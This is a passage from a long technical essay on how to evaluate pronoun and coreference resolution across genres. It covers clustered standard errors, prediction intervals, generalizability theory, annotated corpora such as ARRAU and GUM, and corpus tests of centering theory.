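The 0.1 is an assumption, because Walker did not publish scores for each dialogue. Evaluations of language models give some idea of what is realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error of a score grows when the calculation accounts for questions that come in groups. Putting those ratios into the design-effect formula gives an approximate *r* for each test.

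| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (maths problems, each in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage, almost the same as the number of pronouns per pump dialogue. With these values of *r*, Walker's 81 pronouns would be equivalent to between 9 and 34 independent ones. Dividing the chi-square for Hobbs by the design effect is a rough correction that assumes the same clustering in all three samples. It leaves 9.8 if *r* is 0.1, which is still significant, and 2.7 if *r* is 0.54, which is not. The published counts are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. BFP's drop from 90 on the novel to 79 on *Newsweek* is even less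 secure. Its chi-square is 4.6 against a threshold of 3.84, so a design effect just above 1.2 would make it insignificant.

Researchers who have the scores for each dialogue don't need to assume an *r*. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which come from the data:

SE² = (1/*n*²) × Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (score − mean score))²

Suppose, for illustration, that the first four dialogues had 16 pronouns each and the fifth had 17, and that Hobbs's method got 14, 12, 10, 8 and 7 of them right. At its average rate, it would get about 10.1 right in each of the first four and 10.7 in the fifth. The deviations are therefore about 3.9, 1.9, −0.1, −2.1 and −3.7, and their squares add up to 37.1. Dividing the square root of that sum by 81, the total number of pronouns, gives a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, against 5.4 if the pronouns were independent. If the right and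 wrong answers had been spread evenly over the dialogues, the deviations would have cancelled within each dialogue and the standard error would have been smaller.

Some recent benchmarks lose far more than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can recommend maintenance actions, using several thousand questions that are variants of a much smaller set of rules. Its *r* averages 0.90, so the questions are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. For a model scoring 75%, the interval grows from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and three leading models within a point of one another can no longer be separated. Even a tiny *r* matters when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by its 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For the score differences between neighbouring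 models in the ranking, the median *r* was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. The design effect for one pair was 31.5, because most of the gap between the two models came from particular subjects.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five clusters as essentially descriptive, and Walker's dialogues have only five. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in simulated tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model with a term for the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

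No formula helps with the novel as a genre when the sample is one chapter of one novel, because that is a single cluster. BFP's 20-point gap between Hailey and Hemingway suggests how much the choice of text can matter. With only one text per genre, the effect of the genre can't be separated from the effect of the text.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists encountered this problem with words before computational linguists did with genres. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell a thought experiment that Coleman devised in 1964 in *Can We Count on LLMs?* Suppose people do some task equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks sets of nouns and verbs at random, tests many participants and finds that nouns are significantly easier. Another picks different words and finds that verbs are significantly easier. Each result would hold up with new participants and the same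 words, but both conclusions are false because the experimenters allowed for differences between people and not between words.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect is the same throughout the population of interest, while a random effect varies from one member to another. Clark objected that researchers treated their chosen words as fixed. He asked how many had made the mistake and answered "almost everyone", according to *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*, a volume of a Dutch journal. He proposed a test that counts variation between words, as well as between people, as noise.

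Ball and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4, a leading model of the time. They asked it to count how often "mango" appears in lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right 48% of the time with one wording of the question and 76% with another. When they kept the first wording but replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right 30% of the time. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error is about four points. The two wordings gave results 28 points apart, so someone who tried only one would have reported a margin of error that was much too small.

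Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual tests produced false differences at least ten times as often as they should. They also found that Clark's corrected test is very conservative when the words differ little, so it misses real effects. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that the correction is unnecessary when experimenters have carefully matched the words in the two conditions, or used the same words in both. Their objection applies to Walker's comparison of Hobbs with BFP, which tested both methods on the same pronouns, but not to her comparison of novels with dialogues, which was not matched.

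A third objection is that genres may not be a sample from a larger population. *Statistical inferences*, a guide for corpus linguists, calls groups strata if the researcher cares about exactly those groups, and clusters if they stand for a larger population. It places genres closer to strata, because researchers usually care about each one. It also simulates the mistake of treating clusters as strata. When each study draws five new groups from a large population, the studies' averages vary widely, and intervals that ignore the choice of groups often miss the population's true average.

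Both readings of Walker's data are legitimate, but they support different claims. If the genres are strata, her counts are good evidence that Hobbs's method did worse on these dialogues than on this novel and this magazine. If they are clusters, she has a sample of only three genres. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, draws a parallel distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first but not the second. Even that wider universe contains only questions like the benchmark's, so high accuracy on them is no evidence of how a model would do on another genre.

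### Predicting a genre nobody has tested

Medical researchers have a standard model for results that vary from one study to the next, and it carries over directly if genres take the place of studies:

*y* = μ + *u* + *e*

The observed accuracy in a genre (*y*) is the average accuracy over all genres (μ), plus the difference between this genre's true accuracy and that average (*u*), plus the error from testing a limited number of pronouns (*e*). In this model, *u* follows a normal distribution whose variance, τ², measures how much true accuracy varies between genres. Testing more pronouns per genre reduces *e* but does not change τ².

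*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) shows why the average alone is a poor summary. They compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results were consistent, with 80 invented studies whose results varied widely but had the same average, with the same standard error. A doctor should draw very different conclusions from the two sets. They therefore recommend a prediction interval, which gives a range for the true result in a new study rather than for the average.

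The simplest version treats Hobbs's three accuracies, 88, 89 and 63, as three draws from the population of genres. Their mean is 80 and their standard deviation is 14.7. For *k* genres the interval is

mean ± *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*k*)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new genre's own distance from the average, and the 1/*k* accounts for uncertainty about the average. The multiplier *t* accounts for estimating the spread from few scores. It is close to 2 with many scores but 4.30 with three. The interval is therefore 80 ± 4.30 × 14.7 × 1.155, or 80 ± 73. It runs from about 7% to 153%, so three genres give almost no information about a fourth.

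The impossible accuracy of 153% appears because the normal distribution has no upper limit. Doing the same calculation on log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones) and converting back gives a range from about 6% to 99.7%, which is possible but no more useful. The formula that Higgins and colleagues propose uses one fewer degree of freedom, so its *t* for three genres is 12.7 and its interval is even wider. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis for that choice of degrees of freedom.

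Mátrai and colleagues also simulated every published non-Bayesian method with as few as three studies. Some methods cover 95% of true results on average, but most of their intervals cover nearly everything and a few cover far less. Walker could have produced one of these poor intervals if she had tested Hobbs's method only on the novel and the magazine. The scores of 88% and 89% would have given an interval from about 77% to 99.5%, and the dialogues' 63% is well below that. The two genres happened to agree, and both consisted of edited prose.

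More genres help, though only up to a point. The table assumes that the spread stays at 14.7 points.

| Genres tested | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for one new genre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±37 points | ±73 points |
| 5 | ±18 | ±45 |
| 10 | ±11 | ±35 |
| 20 | ±7 | ±32 |

With unlimited genres, the interval for the average would shrink to zero, but the interval for a new genre would stop shrinking at about ±29 points because genres would still differ. A narrower prediction requires information about the new genre. Higgins and colleagues base the model on exchangeability, a judgement that nobody can tell in advance which results will be higher. They reject the common idea that it requires a random sample of studies. If the new genre is a phone call about a broken boiler, most people would expect a score nearer 63 than 88, so it is not exchangeable with the novel. The remedy is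 to include the known features in the model and treat only the remaining differences as random. Walker's features, such as the number of speakers and whether they speak or type, are a natural place to start, but three genres are too few to estimate the effect of any of them.

### Separating systems from genres

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in the 1970s, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. The researcher decides what the scores should distinguish, such as pupils or systems, and which conditions could reasonably have been different, like the examiner or the genre. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study, or D-study, then uses these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

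Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example in which three language models, each with four versions of the instructions, rate 120 requests written by learners of English. When one model repeats its ratings with one version, the runs agree at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when differences between models and wordings count as error, a single rating has a reliability of 0.74. Five repeated runs raise this only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raise it to 0.88. Adding pronouns from the same five dialogues is like repeating runs, because it doesn't sample any new dialogues.

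With systems in place of learners and genres in place of raters, there are three sources of variance. Systems can differ in overall quality (σ²ₛ), genres can differ in difficulty (σ²g), and a system can do unusually well or badly in a particular genre (σ²ₛg). For an average over *n* genres, the theory has two coefficients:

ranking: σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛg/*n*)

level: σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + (σ²g + σ²ₛg)/*n*)

The ranking coefficient leaves out genre difficulty because a genre that is harder for every system doesn't change their order. Genre difficulty does lower the level coefficient because it changes the scores themselves. Walker's six scores and the ten from Tetreault's comparison on news and fiction give very different variance estimates.

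| Source of variance | Walker (2 methods, 3 genres) | Tetreault (5 methods, 2 genres) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0 (0%) | 112 (84%) |
| Genre | 202 (92%) | 2 (2%) |
| Method in a particular genre, with sampling noise | 18 (8%) | 20 (15%) |

In Tetreault's data nearly all the variation lies between methods, and the ranking coefficient is 0.92. This is weak evidence that genre hardly matters, because both his genres are written prose, while Walker's include the dialogues. Her two methods also happen to be about equally good, so her scores can't be used to rank them. The estimates depend as much on which genres the researcher chose as on the methods, and with so few genres they are very rough. Even in Kishore's simulation, a variance estimated from three models had a 95% interval that ran from about a quarter of the estimate to more than 50 times it.

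A high coefficient does not make the scores correct. Kishore built a bias toward longer answers into all three simulated models, and neither the reliability figures nor the agreement with human raters revealed it. It appeared only in a separate check that compared the gap between model and human scores with answer length.

### How many genres, documents and pronouns

Pronouns from the same document are the easiest to collect, but extra ones soon add little information. However long the documents are, the number of effective cases cannot exceed the number of documents divided by *r*. Five dialogues with an *r* of 0.1 therefore give no more information than 50 independent pronouns, which would leave an interval of about ±13 points around Hobbs's 63%.

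A D-study can show how best to divide a fixed budget. Suppose a team can annotate 1,200 pronouns. Suppose also that the genre variance is 200, as in Walker's data, that accuracy averages 80%, and that *r* within a genre is 0.1. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Design (genres × documents × pronouns) | Error of the average over genres | Error of each genre's score |
|---|---|---|
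| 3 × 20 × 20 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 × 80 × 5 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| 12 × 5 × 20 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 12 × 20 × 5 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Someone who wants to know how a system performs across genres in general should spend the budget on testing more genres, which halves the error of the average. Someone who will use the system on three known genres should test only those three, with as many documents as possible. In both cases, many documents with few pronouns each work better than a few documents with many pronouns each, although each new document takes time to find and prepare.

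Detecting small differences between systems takes larger samples. By Miller's calculation, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models four times out of five, if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. With 16 questions per document and an *r* of 0.1 for the difference between the models, it needs about 2,400 questions in 150 documents. With five questions per document, it needs about 1,360 questions in 270 documents. A team that wants to detect such a difference separately in each of twelve genres needs twelve times as many questions and documents.

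*Random effects meta‐analysis*, a simulation study, found that the conventional interval for an average needs at least ten studies when results vary a lot, and by the same reasoning ten genres is a reasonable minimum. With fewer than five, a report should give a table of scores by genre and make no claim about other genres. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends first running a small pilot, covering the factors that will vary in actual use, to find out where the variance lies. Miller adds that anyone who estimates variance from part of a test should draw whole clusters, since a few pronouns from each dialogue would conceal how alike the rest are. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered errors from a table of scores for each item, so the calculations are no longer an obstacle. Annotation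 is the expensive part, because the 12 × 20 × 5 design needs 240 documents from twelve genres, and people must mark all of them by the same rules.

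## Annotated reference corpora: what they contain and how they test a theory

Marking 240 documents from twelve genres by the same rules takes a team, and the team's decisions affect every score later reported on the corpus. The builders of three corpora have described their decisions in detail. GNOME contains descriptions of museum objects and leaflets for patients. ARRAU contains news, spoken stories, task dialogues and the GNOME texts. GUM, from Georgetown University, contains sixteen genres of English, and its extra test set, GENTLE, adds eight more.

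### Building a corpus

The team first chooses the genres. Nobody has a complete list of English genres to sample at random, so the choice depends on what the team wants to study and which texts it can get. Uryupina, Artstein and colleagues (2017), in *Annotating a broad range of anaphoric phenomena, in a variety of genres*, explain how they chose the texts for ARRAU. They took news articles that other projects had already marked for grammar and rhetorical structure, so that researchers could study how grammar and rhetorical structure affect reference. They added stories and dialogues because the best-known corpora of the time contained only news or broadcasts.

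The team then writes the annotation scheme, which specifies what annotators mark. In "John walked toward the house. The door was open", readers understand that the door belongs to the house, although the second sentence doesn't mention the house. Linguists call this link bridging. OntoNotes, the most widely used corpus for coreference, does not mark bridging, things mentioned only once, or the "it" in "It is four o'clock", which refers to nothing. ARRAU marks all three. Poesio, Camilleri and colleagues (2024) point out in *The ARRAU 3.0 Corpus* that nobody can test whether a system recognises an empty "it" on a corpus that leaves such words unmarked.

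Next, two people annotate the same sample independently. Correcting their agreement for chance matters most when one label is rare. *MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) annotated 101 typed conversations from the building game Minecraft and labelled 149 of 7,600 expressions, or 2%, as ambiguous. If two annotators each gave that label to a random 2% of the expressions, they would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.1% of them. If two real annotators agreed on 97%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only (0.970 − 0.961)/(1 − 0.961) = 0.23.

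Kappa in its basic form also treats every disagreement as total. In the Minecraft conversations, one player tells another how to build something from coloured blocks, and the annotators list the blocks that each expression refers to. If one of them lists all eight blocks of a tower and the other lists seven, they have almost agreed. Krippendorff's alpha can allow for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

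In this invented example, the annotators differ on one expression out of three.

| Expression | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| "the tower" | 8 green blocks | 7 of the same blocks |
| "the corner" | 1 red block | the same block |
| "the roof" | 4 yellow blocks | the same blocks |

If only identical lists count as agreement, the observed disagreement is 1/3. The disagreement expected by chance is the average disagreement over all possible pairs of the six pooled answers. Of the 15 pairs, 13 differ, so alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.867 = 0.62. With partial credit, the distance between two answers is the share of their blocks that appears in only one of them, which is 1/8 for the tower. The observed disagreement falls to 0.125/3 = 0.042, the expected disagreement is 12.125/15 = 0.808, and alpha is 0.95. Both calculations use the same annotation, so an agreement figure means little without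 the rule for what counts as a disagreement. Madge and colleagues report a preliminary kappa of 0.43, from two annotators and about 400 expressions. They regard this as a lower bound because many of the disagreements concerned slightly different sets of blocks.

Some kinds of annotation are much more reliable than others. In *Centering*, Poesio, Stevenson and colleagues (2004) measured agreement on the GNOME corpus separately for each kind.

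| What the annotators marked | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Boundaries of clauses and similar units | 0.90 |
| Grammatical gender | 0.89 |
| Grammatical role (subject, object and so on) | 0.85 |
| Singular or plural | 0.84 |
| Type of clause | 0.76 |
| Thematic role (who acts, who undergoes the action) | 0.35 |

They gave up on marking thematic roles, and so could not test the versions of centering that rank things by those roles. This kind of test can't be used on a theory whose terms people can't apply consistently, whether or not the theory is true. In a sample of 200 noun phrases, both annotators marked 79% of the identity links, and only one of them had noticed most of the rest. The annotators marked just 22% of the bridging links in the same way.

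When annotators disagree, someone has to decide which answer goes into the corpus, a step called adjudication. The GNOME annotators discussed their bridging links several times and went over the corpus more than once. Levine and Zeldes (2025), who added bridging to GUM in *GUMBridge*, found low agreement in a pilot on the test set. They analysed the disagreements, changed their categories, wrote much longer guidelines and then revised the test set themselves. The revised annotations are probably more consistent, but they depend heavily on the judgement of the two people who wrote the guidelines.

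Errors can remain after all of this. Three shared tasks, which are public competitions on common data, exposed faults in ARRAU's guidelines and in how software had split its text into words, so its builders re-annotated it for a third release. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection in which a simple reference system scored 6.8 out of 100 on CorefLat, a corpus of Latin literature. The organisers then found that their conversion software had dropped some of the coreference marks. After they fixed it, the same system scored 37 in a preliminary run. Latin may still be hard, but most of the apparent difficulty came from the conversion error.

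Finally, the team divides the texts into a training set, a development set for adjusting systems and a test set. Levine and Zeldes note that when a corpus has no official split, researchers rotate through their own divisions, which makes their results hard to compare. The split also determines what a test score measures. In CorefLat, the test set takes roughly the first tenth of each of four works. The rest of the corpus contains the same authors and stories, so a system trained on it gets an in-domain score. GUM's ordinary test set is also in-domain, because its sixteen genres all appear in the training set. None of GENTLE's eight genres, which include poetry, mathematical proofs and live esports commentary, appears there, so testing a GUM-trained system on GENTLE gives an out-of-domain score.

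### What the main corpora contain

Corpus sizes are usually in tokens, which are words and punctuation marks.

| Corpus | Size | Kinds of language | What is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown (1964) | 1 million words | 15 categories of American prose printed in 1961 | Parts of speech |
| Penn Treebank (1990s) | About 1 million words of parsed news, plus other texts | *Wall Street Journal*, part of Brown, phone calls | Parts of speech, parse trees |
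| OntoNotes 5.0 (2013) | Over 1.5 million words of English, plus Chinese and Arabic | News, magazines, broadcasts, phone calls, web pages, the Bible | Parse trees, word senses, names, who did what to whom, coreference |
| ARRAU, release 2 | 348,000 tokens | News, task dialogues, spoken stories, museum texts and medicine leaflets | Coreference, bridging, references to events and plans, ambiguity |
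| GUM 12 with GENTLE (2025) | 291,000 tokens | 24 genres of English | Syntax, entities, coreference, bridging, rhetorical structure |
| CorefUD 1.4 (2026) | 7.7 million words | 29 datasets in 19 languages | Coreference, syntax (partly by software) |
| MDC-R (2025) | 29,000 tokens | Typed building dialogues | Coreference, bridging, references to blocks |

The annotations in Brown and the Penn Treebank don't extend beyond the sentence, so researchers can't use these corpora alone to check whether a program has found the right antecedent. Webber, Egg and Kordoni (2012), in *Discourse structure and language technology*, recall that early work on discourse lacked both large electronic collections and shared annotated corpora. OntoNotes filled much of this gap for coreference. Researchers can also use its layers of annotation to test, for example, whether pronouns with an antecedent in the same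 clause are easier to resolve.

CorefUD is the largest of the coreference collections because it gathers corpora that other teams built and converts them to one format, but their annotation rules still differ. A corpus of German newspaper commentary has 76 coreferring mentions per thousand words, while one of Turkish has 390. Part of that difference comes from the languages and part from the rules. For example, the annotators of LitBank, a corpus of English fiction, marked only six types of entity. Some teams also limited how far back an annotator could look. One group of CorefUD's ancient-language corpora has a limit of 13 sentences, and the Czech dialogue corpus PDTSC cuts conversations into stretches of 50 sentences and marks coreference only within each one. Such limits make annotation practical, but they can remove the long-distance references that both methods failed to resolve in the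 pump dialogues.

Walker wanted a corpus that covered four differences: text or interaction, equal or unequal partners, speech or typing, and human or computer partners. OntoNotes, ARRAU and GUM all contain both text and interaction. GUM includes spontaneous face-to-face conversation between equals. In the Minecraft corpus, which is the closest to Walker's own data, the partners have unequal roles. An Architect who can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks types instructions to a Builder who has never seen the target. ARRAU includes TRAINS, 114 spoken dialogues in which two people plan rail shipments. The Minecraft corpus's annotation scheme is derived from ARRAU's, so a researcher can compare spoken and typed task dialogue under similar rules. The difference between human and computer partners is the least well covered. The nearest case in CorefUD is the part of the Czech PDTSC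 that comes from a project on a virtual companion for lonely people.

No single corpus meets the whole request. ARRAU comes closest because it has news, stories, expository writing and task dialogue. Its task dialogues, called TRAINS, contain 84,000 tokens, far more than Walker's five conversations. One-word mentions, mostly pronouns, make up 55% of mentions in TRAINS and 30% in the news, and 18% of mentions in TRAINS refer to a kind of thing in general, against 4% in the news. However, Levine and Zeldes warn that the annotation is inconsistent across ARRAU's four parts, and add that researchers have used only its news to test bridging systems. GUM has more genres and more consistent annotation rules but no task dialogue, and its how-to guides are a poor substitute because nobody in them can ask a question.

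### From features to a general theory

In 1997 Walker and Moore proposed four steps, each of which uses a corpus for a different purpose. Walker's earlier repair of BFP is a convenient example.

1. **Feature identification.** Walker found two features in the pump dialogues, the word "now" and the object that the whole task concerns. Others might come from earlier studies or from a program's mistakes.
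2. **Modelling.** Annotators mark a corpus for the features and for the behaviour that they may affect, so that researchers can check whether one predicts the other. A program that learns decision trees can also derive the model from the marks. Walker's model was that "now" sends the listener back to the pump.
3. **Evaluation.** The marked corpus now supplies the correct answers, and a poor score sends researchers back to the first two steps. Walker scored the repaired BFP on the pump dialogues.
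4. **Generalisation.** Researchers reword the features to fit other kinds of discourse, and need a more varied corpus to test them.

The repair stopped at the third step. To take it further, someone would have to replace "the pump" with something like "the object that the participants are working on". In the Minecraft dialogues this might be the structure under construction, and in TRAINS it might be the shipping plan, which nobody can see. The test would be whether "now" still takes the listener back to that object. If it did in the Minecraft dialogues but not in TRAINS, that would suggest that the effect depends on having the object in view.

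Walker and Moore expect results to generalise better when the test data are more varied, and they count tests on different genres and language families as evidence of generality. They also describe a case that partly completed the fourth step. Marti Hearst had written a program that uses repeated words to find changes of subtopic in expository texts. She then used it to find the boundaries between news articles joined end to end, and it did about as well as other programs. This supports the idea that repeated words are a general signal of topic. The new task was probably easier in one respect, because unrelated articles share fewer words than neighbouring sections of one text.

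### Centering tested on museum texts and medicine leaflets

Poesio and colleagues applied this kind of test to centering, the theory behind BFP. Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein had left some of its basic concepts open, including what counts as an utterance and when an utterance mentions something. Earlier studies had compared only a few ways of defining these concepts, and usually a single annotator had marked the data according to one of them. Poesio and colleagues set out to compare many versions of the theory on the same texts.

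They tested three claims. The one-centre claim is that every utterance in a segment except the first has exactly one centre. The pronoun claim is that if an utterance uses a pronoun for anything on the previous utterance's list, it uses one for the centre. The transition claim is that transitions follow an order of preference, with continuing first and rough shifts last.

The texts were museum descriptions and patient leaflets from GNOME, with 505 sentences and 3,345 noun phrases. The annotators marked the features that different versions of centering theory need, such as clauses, grammatical roles, coreference and some bridging links, but not the centres themselves. A program then worked out the utterances and centres under given settings, and counted how many utterances satisfied or violated each claim. Because centering describes preferences, a few violations don't refute it. Poesio and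 colleagues treated the one-centre and pronoun claims as supported if significantly more utterances satisfied them than violated them, and used a test of ordering for the transition claim.

They started with the most common settings, under which each clause with a tensed verb is an utterance and only explicit mentions count. This gave 1,007 utterances. The pronoun claim held in all but 9 of the 274 utterances where it applied. The one-centre claim failed. Exactly one centre was present in 346 utterances, and 498 violated the claim. The other 163 had no centre but began a segment, where the theory allows this.

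One museum text shows why. It introduces a set of "egg vases" as being of exceptional quality, and the next three clauses describe the bases, handles and lids without mentioning the vases. The passage is easy to follow, yet under these settings none of the three clauses has a centre. A researcher can make the theory fit the passage by treating the whole sentence as the utterance, or by counting "the handles" as an implicit mention of the vases. The table shows the effect of each change when the program also uses word order to break ties in the ranking.

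| Utterance | Implicit mentions count? | One-centre claim violated | Pronoun claim violated | Transition claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | No | 46.3% | 3.6% | Yes |
| Sentence | No | 37.2% | 5.1% | Yes |
| Clause | Yes | 31.9% | 3.7% | No |
| Sentence | Yes | 23.5% | 7.4% | Weakly |

The one-centre percentages are shares of all utterances, and the pronoun percentages are shares of the utterances to which that claim applied. The one-centre claim has significant support only in the two rows where implicit mentions count. Both changes, however, make the pronoun claim do worse, so the settings that make the texts look most coherent are not the ones that best explain the pronouns. For example, in a passage about a pair of stands, one sentence says that someone altered one stand "to make it the same height as the other". If "one stand" implicitly mentions the pair, the pair becomes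 the centre, and the sentence violates the pronoun claim because it uses a pronoun for the single stand and none for the pair.

How the things mentioned in an utterance were ranked mattered less than how "utterance" and "mention" were defined, although researchers had argued most about the ranking. Ranking by word order instead of grammatical role reduced pronoun violations only from 31 to 30. Strube and Hahn's ranking, which puts familiar things first, supported the transition claim more strongly. Their own version of that claim, that the top-ranked thing in one utterance should usually be the centre of the next, failed under every setting.

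The genres also differed under the common settings, with exactly one centre in 44% of museum utterances and 27% of leaflet utterances. Leaflets constantly address the reader as "you", which the common settings ignore. When Poesio and colleagues counted "you" as a mention, with clauses as utterances, the number of leaflet utterances that satisfied the claim rose from 164 to 273, while the number for museum texts did not change. This decision was enough to give the claim significant support overall, and its effect would not have been visible in a corpus of only museum texts.

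One leaflet tells parents that a child's treatment should last no more than five days "unless your doctor has told you to use it for longer". "It" refers to a cream that the two preceding clauses do not mention. By the end of a leaflet, the product is prominent enough for the writer to return to it with a pronoun, much as Walker's experts did with the pump. The global focus is therefore not limited to people who have an object in front of them.

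The test gave the theory mixed support. The pronoun claim held under every setting, but it rules out little. Under the common settings, 76 of the 217 personal pronouns (35%) referred to something other than the centre. Most of these did not violate the claim, because the utterance had no centre or also used a pronoun for the centre. A program that always chose the centre as antecedent would still get these pronouns wrong, so a well-supported rule about discourse can be a poor method for resolving pronouns.

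The one-centre claim has many exceptions even under favourable settings. They make up 20 to 25% of utterances according to the paper's abstract, and the lowest figure in its results is 17%, when "you" counts as a mention. Some of the exceptions are coherent. A description of a cabinet mentions a portrait of Louis XIV, then says that France defeated three armies in the Dutch Wars, and then explains that the cabinet celebrates the treaty that ended the wars. No explicit mention links the sentence about the wars to the one before it, but the reader can see why it is there. Poesio and colleagues concluded that repeated reference to the same things is only one source of coherence, and that the theory needs to be paired with an account of how statements relate to one another.

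They also cite evidence for centering from Nikiforos Karamanis, who compared the order of statements in museum texts from the same corpus with other possible orders. Under the settings he used, more than half of the utterances in the real texts violated the one-centre claim, but about 70% of the alternative orders had more violations. Writers seem to favour the kind of order the theory predicts, though they often depart from it.

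A corpus can't show whether a violation makes a text harder to read, which is what the theory is ultimately about. Poesio and colleagues say that only behavioural experiments, such as measurements of reading time, can do that. The texts also suited the theory, since most of them describe one object or product at length. The main comparison used only written texts and left out GNOME's tutorial dialogues, so it provides no evidence about centering in conversation. Because the team tried many settings on one set of texts, the best combination still needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to choose it.

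### Objections to reference corpora

Annotation is expensive, and a budget spread over many genres leaves little for each. Novák and colleagues explain that coreference gets harder and more expensive to mark as a document grows, because the annotator has to keep track of everyone and everything mentioned. GENTLE has 18,000 tokens and 379 bridging links across eight genres, an average of about 2,250 tokens and 47 links per genre. If a system resolved 60% of the links in one of these genres, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, even assuming the links were independent. Novák and colleagues left two corpora of under 11,000 words out of their competition because such small samples had distorted the average.

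Corpus builders can save work by adding new annotations to texts that already have others. Levine and Zeldes used GUM's existing annotations of entities, coreference and which things were new to the reader, and their software highlighted phrases that often signal bridging. This adds no texts, but small samples matter less for averaging over many genres than for ranking systems on poetry alone.

Another complaint is that a corpus records one correct answer where readers may reasonably differ. In a TRAINS dialogue, one speaker proposes to collect bananas at Avon and the other later says "load bananas". Whether these are the same bananas depends on whether the speakers mean a particular shipment or bananas in general. In one Minecraft conversation, the Architect called a whole green pillar "the green block", and the Builder asked whether this meant the pillar or the block at its top. The annotators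 recorded what the Architect meant because the annotation scheme cannot record each speaker's understanding separately.

In the first release of ARRAU, described in *Anaphoric Annotation in the ARRAU Corpus* (Poesio and Artstein 2008), annotators could already record several antecedents for an ambiguous expression, which answers part of this objection. Rebecca Passonneau and Diane Litman, whose work Walker and Moore describe, instead asked seven people to mark where a storyteller moved on to a new intention, and used the boundaries that three or four of the seven agreed on. Both approaches keep information that adjudication throws away, but CoNLL F1 still compares a system's groups with a single correct grouping, so a system that finds the second reasonable reading loses points.

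Much of the material is also old. Levine and Zeldes observe that the three corpora researchers normally use to test English bridging consist entirely of *Wall Street Journal* articles from more than 30 years ago, which predate everyday expressions such as "cell phone". The articles are still useful because successive projects have annotated them for syntax, argument structure, rhetorical structure and reference, so researchers can study how these interact. But they do not represent English in general. GUM addresses the age problem by adding new documents every year.

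Repeated use of one test set also tends to inflate the best score. Suppose twenty teams each submit a system that is truly right 80% of the time, and the test has 1,000 independent cases. If the systems' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score about 82.4% by luck, and we should expect it to fall back to 80% on new cases. Real systems tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the gain from luck is about 1.7 points, still large enough to decide a competition.

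Researchers can also design their systems around what a corpus tests. Uryupina and colleagues argue that most coreference systems of their time concentrated on relatively easy cases, partly because OntoNotes had a simple annotation scheme. They cite a leading system whose designers deliberately went after "easy victories" and avoided "uphill battles". The remedy is to keep changing the test, though this doesn't help if developers still choose designs by their scores on the old one. The shared tasks on ARRAU added bridging and references to events, the CorefUD competition added five datasets in 2026, and GENTLE supplies genres that a system trained on GUM has not seen.

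Language models raise a newer problem, because their makers train them on vast amounts of public text, which may include the test documents. GUM draws heavily on the open web, and anyone can download its annotations. A model trained on a test document may have learned what happens in it, or even the answers if its training data included the annotations. Outsiders usually can't check, since most makers of leading models do not publish their training data.

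Adding new annotations to old texts guards against a model having seen the answers, but not against it having seen the texts. GUM had 2,192 bridging links in version 11, and Levine and Zeldes released 5,698 for version 12 in December 2025, so a model trained before then could not have learned most of them, though one trained since may have. Test designers can also hold back the answers and score submissions on their own server, which works as long as the answers stay private. They can also compare a model's scores on documents of the same genre published before and after its training ended, as GUM's yearly additions allow. A clear drop on the newer documents would suggest leakage, but because one year adds few documents per genre, it could also mean that the new ones were harder.

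## Trained systems tested outside the genre they were trained on

Hobbs's method and BFP consist of rules about grammar and the current topic, and a person can apply them unchanged to a novel or a pump dialogue. Most later systems instead learn from an annotated corpus, as a training program adjusts them until their answers match the annotators'. Such a system may fail on another kind of text because it has learned which words go together in its training texts and the new text uses different words. The two rule-based methods cannot fail for this reason.

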